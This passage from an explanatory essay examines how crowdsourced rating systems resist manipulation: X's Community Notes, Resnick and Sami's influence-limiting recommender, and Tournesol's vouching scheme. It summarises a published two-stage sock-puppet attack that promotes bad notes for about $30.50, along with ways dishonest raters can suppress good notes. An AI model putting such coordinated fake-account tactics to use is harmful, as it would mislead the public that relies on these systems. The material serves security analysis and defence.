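The opposite error, in which a true note stays hidden, seems to be common. It happens when one side dislikes the note or too few people rate it. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes written between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people have usually stopped looking at the post.

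### Suppressing good notes

We can't easily measure how many good notes the real system misses, because there is no agreed list of good notes. Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes whose quality they set themselves, with 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They ran X's published algorithm on these ratings. Even with honest raters, the algorithm left at least about 40% of helpful notes unpublished under most conditions.

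They then made some raters mark good notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters always did this, the algorithm published no helpful notes, although these raters weren't coordinating. In another simulation, the bad raters attacked only notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of that side's helpful notes without affecting the other side's. If the honest raters were polarised or mainly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% could suppress nine tenths of the notes they targeted.

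To catch such people, X removes raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked while bad raters were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched those decisions and the filter stopped removing them. The AI system that scored sources by their agreement with the majority has the same weakness.

These percentages would require a large operation. Truong and colleagues' data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. But someone who wants to influence a single note needs far fewer.

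### Promoting bad notes for $30.50

Selvam and colleagues studied that case. Several of them work on Community Notes at X, so they had an interest in the system looking secure, but their results were unfavourable to it. The attack has two stages.

1. The attacker's accounts rate ordinary notes in a way that gives them different positions on the scale. Some act like left-wing users and others like right-wing ones.
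2. They all rate the target note as helpful, which looks like agreement between opponents.

For the first stage, the attacker needs to predict how a note will score. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to do this from the text alone, using X's public data. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes, and the accounts' factors ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

They then calculated how many extra ratings would lift real notes above 0.40. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median intercepts, or 10.7% if the attacker could reach more extreme positions. None of the notes bad enough for X to label "not helpful" could be lifted with fewer than ten. Phone plans for ten accounts would cost about $3 a month each, and the labour for ten ratings about 50 cents, for a total of $30.50.

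A "not helpful" rating can even raise a note's intercept. Suppose ten raters with factors of 0.5 all rate a note "helpful", which gives it an intercept of 0.35 in the simplified model above. If a more extreme user from the same side, with a factor of 1, then rates it "not helpful", the intercept rises to 0.58. This makes some sense, since a note that was popular merely because it suited that side should have appealed most to the side's most extreme member. But an attacker can produce the same effect on purpose, and Selvam and colleagues consider it undesirable.

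The $30.50 applies to the core formula, and X has other rules that make the attack harder:

- It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. This would stop the note in the last example, but not an attacker with accounts on both sides.
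- As a result of this research, it also recalculates scores using only ratings that it has asked people for, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much.

The last rule uses the same principle as Facebook's survey. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get ten of them chosen, and the cost would rise to about $3,000. Popular notes also attract new ratings once they appear, and those ratings may remove a bad note. But as Selvam and colleagues describe it, the new rule can only hold notes back, so it can't restore a good note that false accounts have voted down, which is the problem Truong and colleagues found.

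Most of these rules are based on how people rate, not on whether the notes are true, but they can still make mistakes. For example, twenty doctors who independently reject the same false notes about insulin will have similar records, and might look like one person with twenty accounts.

### What the designer still decides

Handing the ratings to the public leaves several decisions with the company:

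| Decision | What X does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rate | Accepts volunteers who meet its conditions | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| How to check identity | Requires a phone number from a trusted carrier | People without one can't take part, and an attacker can buy several |
| How much agreement to require | Sets the threshold at 0.40 | A higher threshold hides more good notes, and a lower one shows more bad ones |
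| Which disagreement counts | Uses one scale, usually political | People on both sides may share the same mistake |
| Whose ratings to discard | Removes those that look coordinated or disagree too often with the outcome | Honest minorities may look like attackers |

None of these decisions requires an opinion about a particular note or newspaper, so a designer could make them all and still not judge any source herself. But she could also try thresholds of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 and keep the one that shows the notes she agrees with, which would end her neutrality without changing any ratings. Because X publishes its code and data, outsiders can at least rerun the scoring with another threshold and see which notes it would have shown. They could do the same with Facebook's survey only if the company released the answers.

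Publishing the data also helps attackers, who need it to train the model for the first stage. Selvam and colleagues say X can't make this harder without giving up some of its openness. They think stricter identity checks would shut out some honest raters, and that checking scores against a sample of raters, as X now does, is more promising.

### Letting raters earn their influence

Another way to limit false accounts is to give new raters very little influence until their ratings have been useful. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* proposes an algorithm for sites that recommend things like films or articles. It works as follows for a user called Tara.

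1. The system predicts whether Tara will like an article.
2. Somebody else rates the article, which changes the prediction.
3. Tara later rates it herself.
4. The system works out whether the other person's rating made the prediction better or worse, and by how much, and adjusts that person's allowance.

A rater can never do more damage than the good they have already done, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. An attacker with n false accounts can therefore do at most c damage altogether, however few honest raters there are.

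Suppose the designer measures damage by squared error and wants 1,000 false accounts to do at most 10 units of damage, so each new rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. If the predicted chance that Tara will like an article is 50%, a new rater who praises it can raise the prediction only to about 51%. If Tara likes the article, the change has reduced the error by about 0.01, and the rater's allowance roughly doubles. If she doesn't, the rater loses the allowance. A rater who always agrees with Tara needs about eight such articles to earn full influence.

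The system made little use of those first eight ratings, although they were all good. Protection against a million false accounts would require a starting allowance of 0.00001, and the same rater would need to rate about 18 articles. So protecting against a thousand times as many false accounts requires about ten more ratings from each honest rater. In general, the information the system loses from each rater grows in proportion to log(n/c).

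Resnick and Sami prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss in the worst case. An honest expert and a lucky guesser look the same at first. If 1,000 false accounts rate articles by tossing coins, about one will get the first ten right, and among a million accounts, about one will get the first 20 right. The system therefore has to distrust anyone with a record that short, including the expert. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system that limits the damage has to ignore honest raters completely.

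Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that the algorithm counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. An attacker might give a rating that does no harm by itself but causes the system to evaluate later ones wrongly.

For films, the designer can avoid judging anyone, because Tara knows whether she enjoyed a film. She can't tell in the same way whether advice about diabetes was correct, so the system may reward raters who share her mistakes. Using a doctor's ratings instead would probably give better medical results, but the designer would then be choosing whose opinion counts as correct. A search engine that gives everyone the same ranking has to make some choice of this kind.

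### Solidago and the people who vouch

Starting everyone with almost no trust is hard on newcomers. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets trusted members vouch for newcomers. The system runs Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely.

Tournesol first trusts people who confirm an email address at an organisation where it is hard to get many addresses. An address at the World Health Organization would qualify, but one from Proton Mail wouldn't, since anyone can open several accounts there. People who confirm a qualifying address have a trust score of 1 and can vouch for others, who can then vouch for more people.

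If a member with a score of 1 vouches for k people, each of them receives 0.8/(k + 5). One person would get 0.13, and ten people would get 0.05 each. Because of the 5, vouching for a second person doesn't halve what the first one gets. The total stays below 0.8, so a corrupt member can't gain much by vouching for a thousand false accounts. If those accounts vouch for others, the chain can add at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on, or 4 in total. Hoang and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every user, in proportion to the user's own trust. EigenTrust, the older method with pre-trusted users, has no such guarantee.

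Tournesol gives limited voting power to members nobody has vouched for, because its users asked for this. For each video, the votes given to people beyond what their trust scores allow can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If 30 fully trusted people have compared a video publicly, the limit is 5. Four members without vouchers would then get a full vote each, but an attacker with 500 such accounts would get a hundredth of a vote per account, or 5 votes against the trusted members' 30.

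The people who run Tournesol decide which email addresses qualify. Their stated reason is to make sure that 500 accounts belong to 500 people. By the earlier test, this decision isn't a judgement of reliability, because a WHO employee who recommends terrible videos gets as much trust as one who recommends excellent ones.

Tournesol still gives certain institutions an advantage, as TrustRank's seeds did, because it accepts their email addresses as proof of identity. The WHO, for example, hires people partly for their knowledge of health, so accepting its addresses gives more influence to people the WHO has already judged competent. A retired nurse with an ordinary email address needs somebody to vouch for her, and people may prefer to vouch for friends who share their views. Tournesol also uses its 100 most active members with enough trust to set the scale for everyone else's scores.
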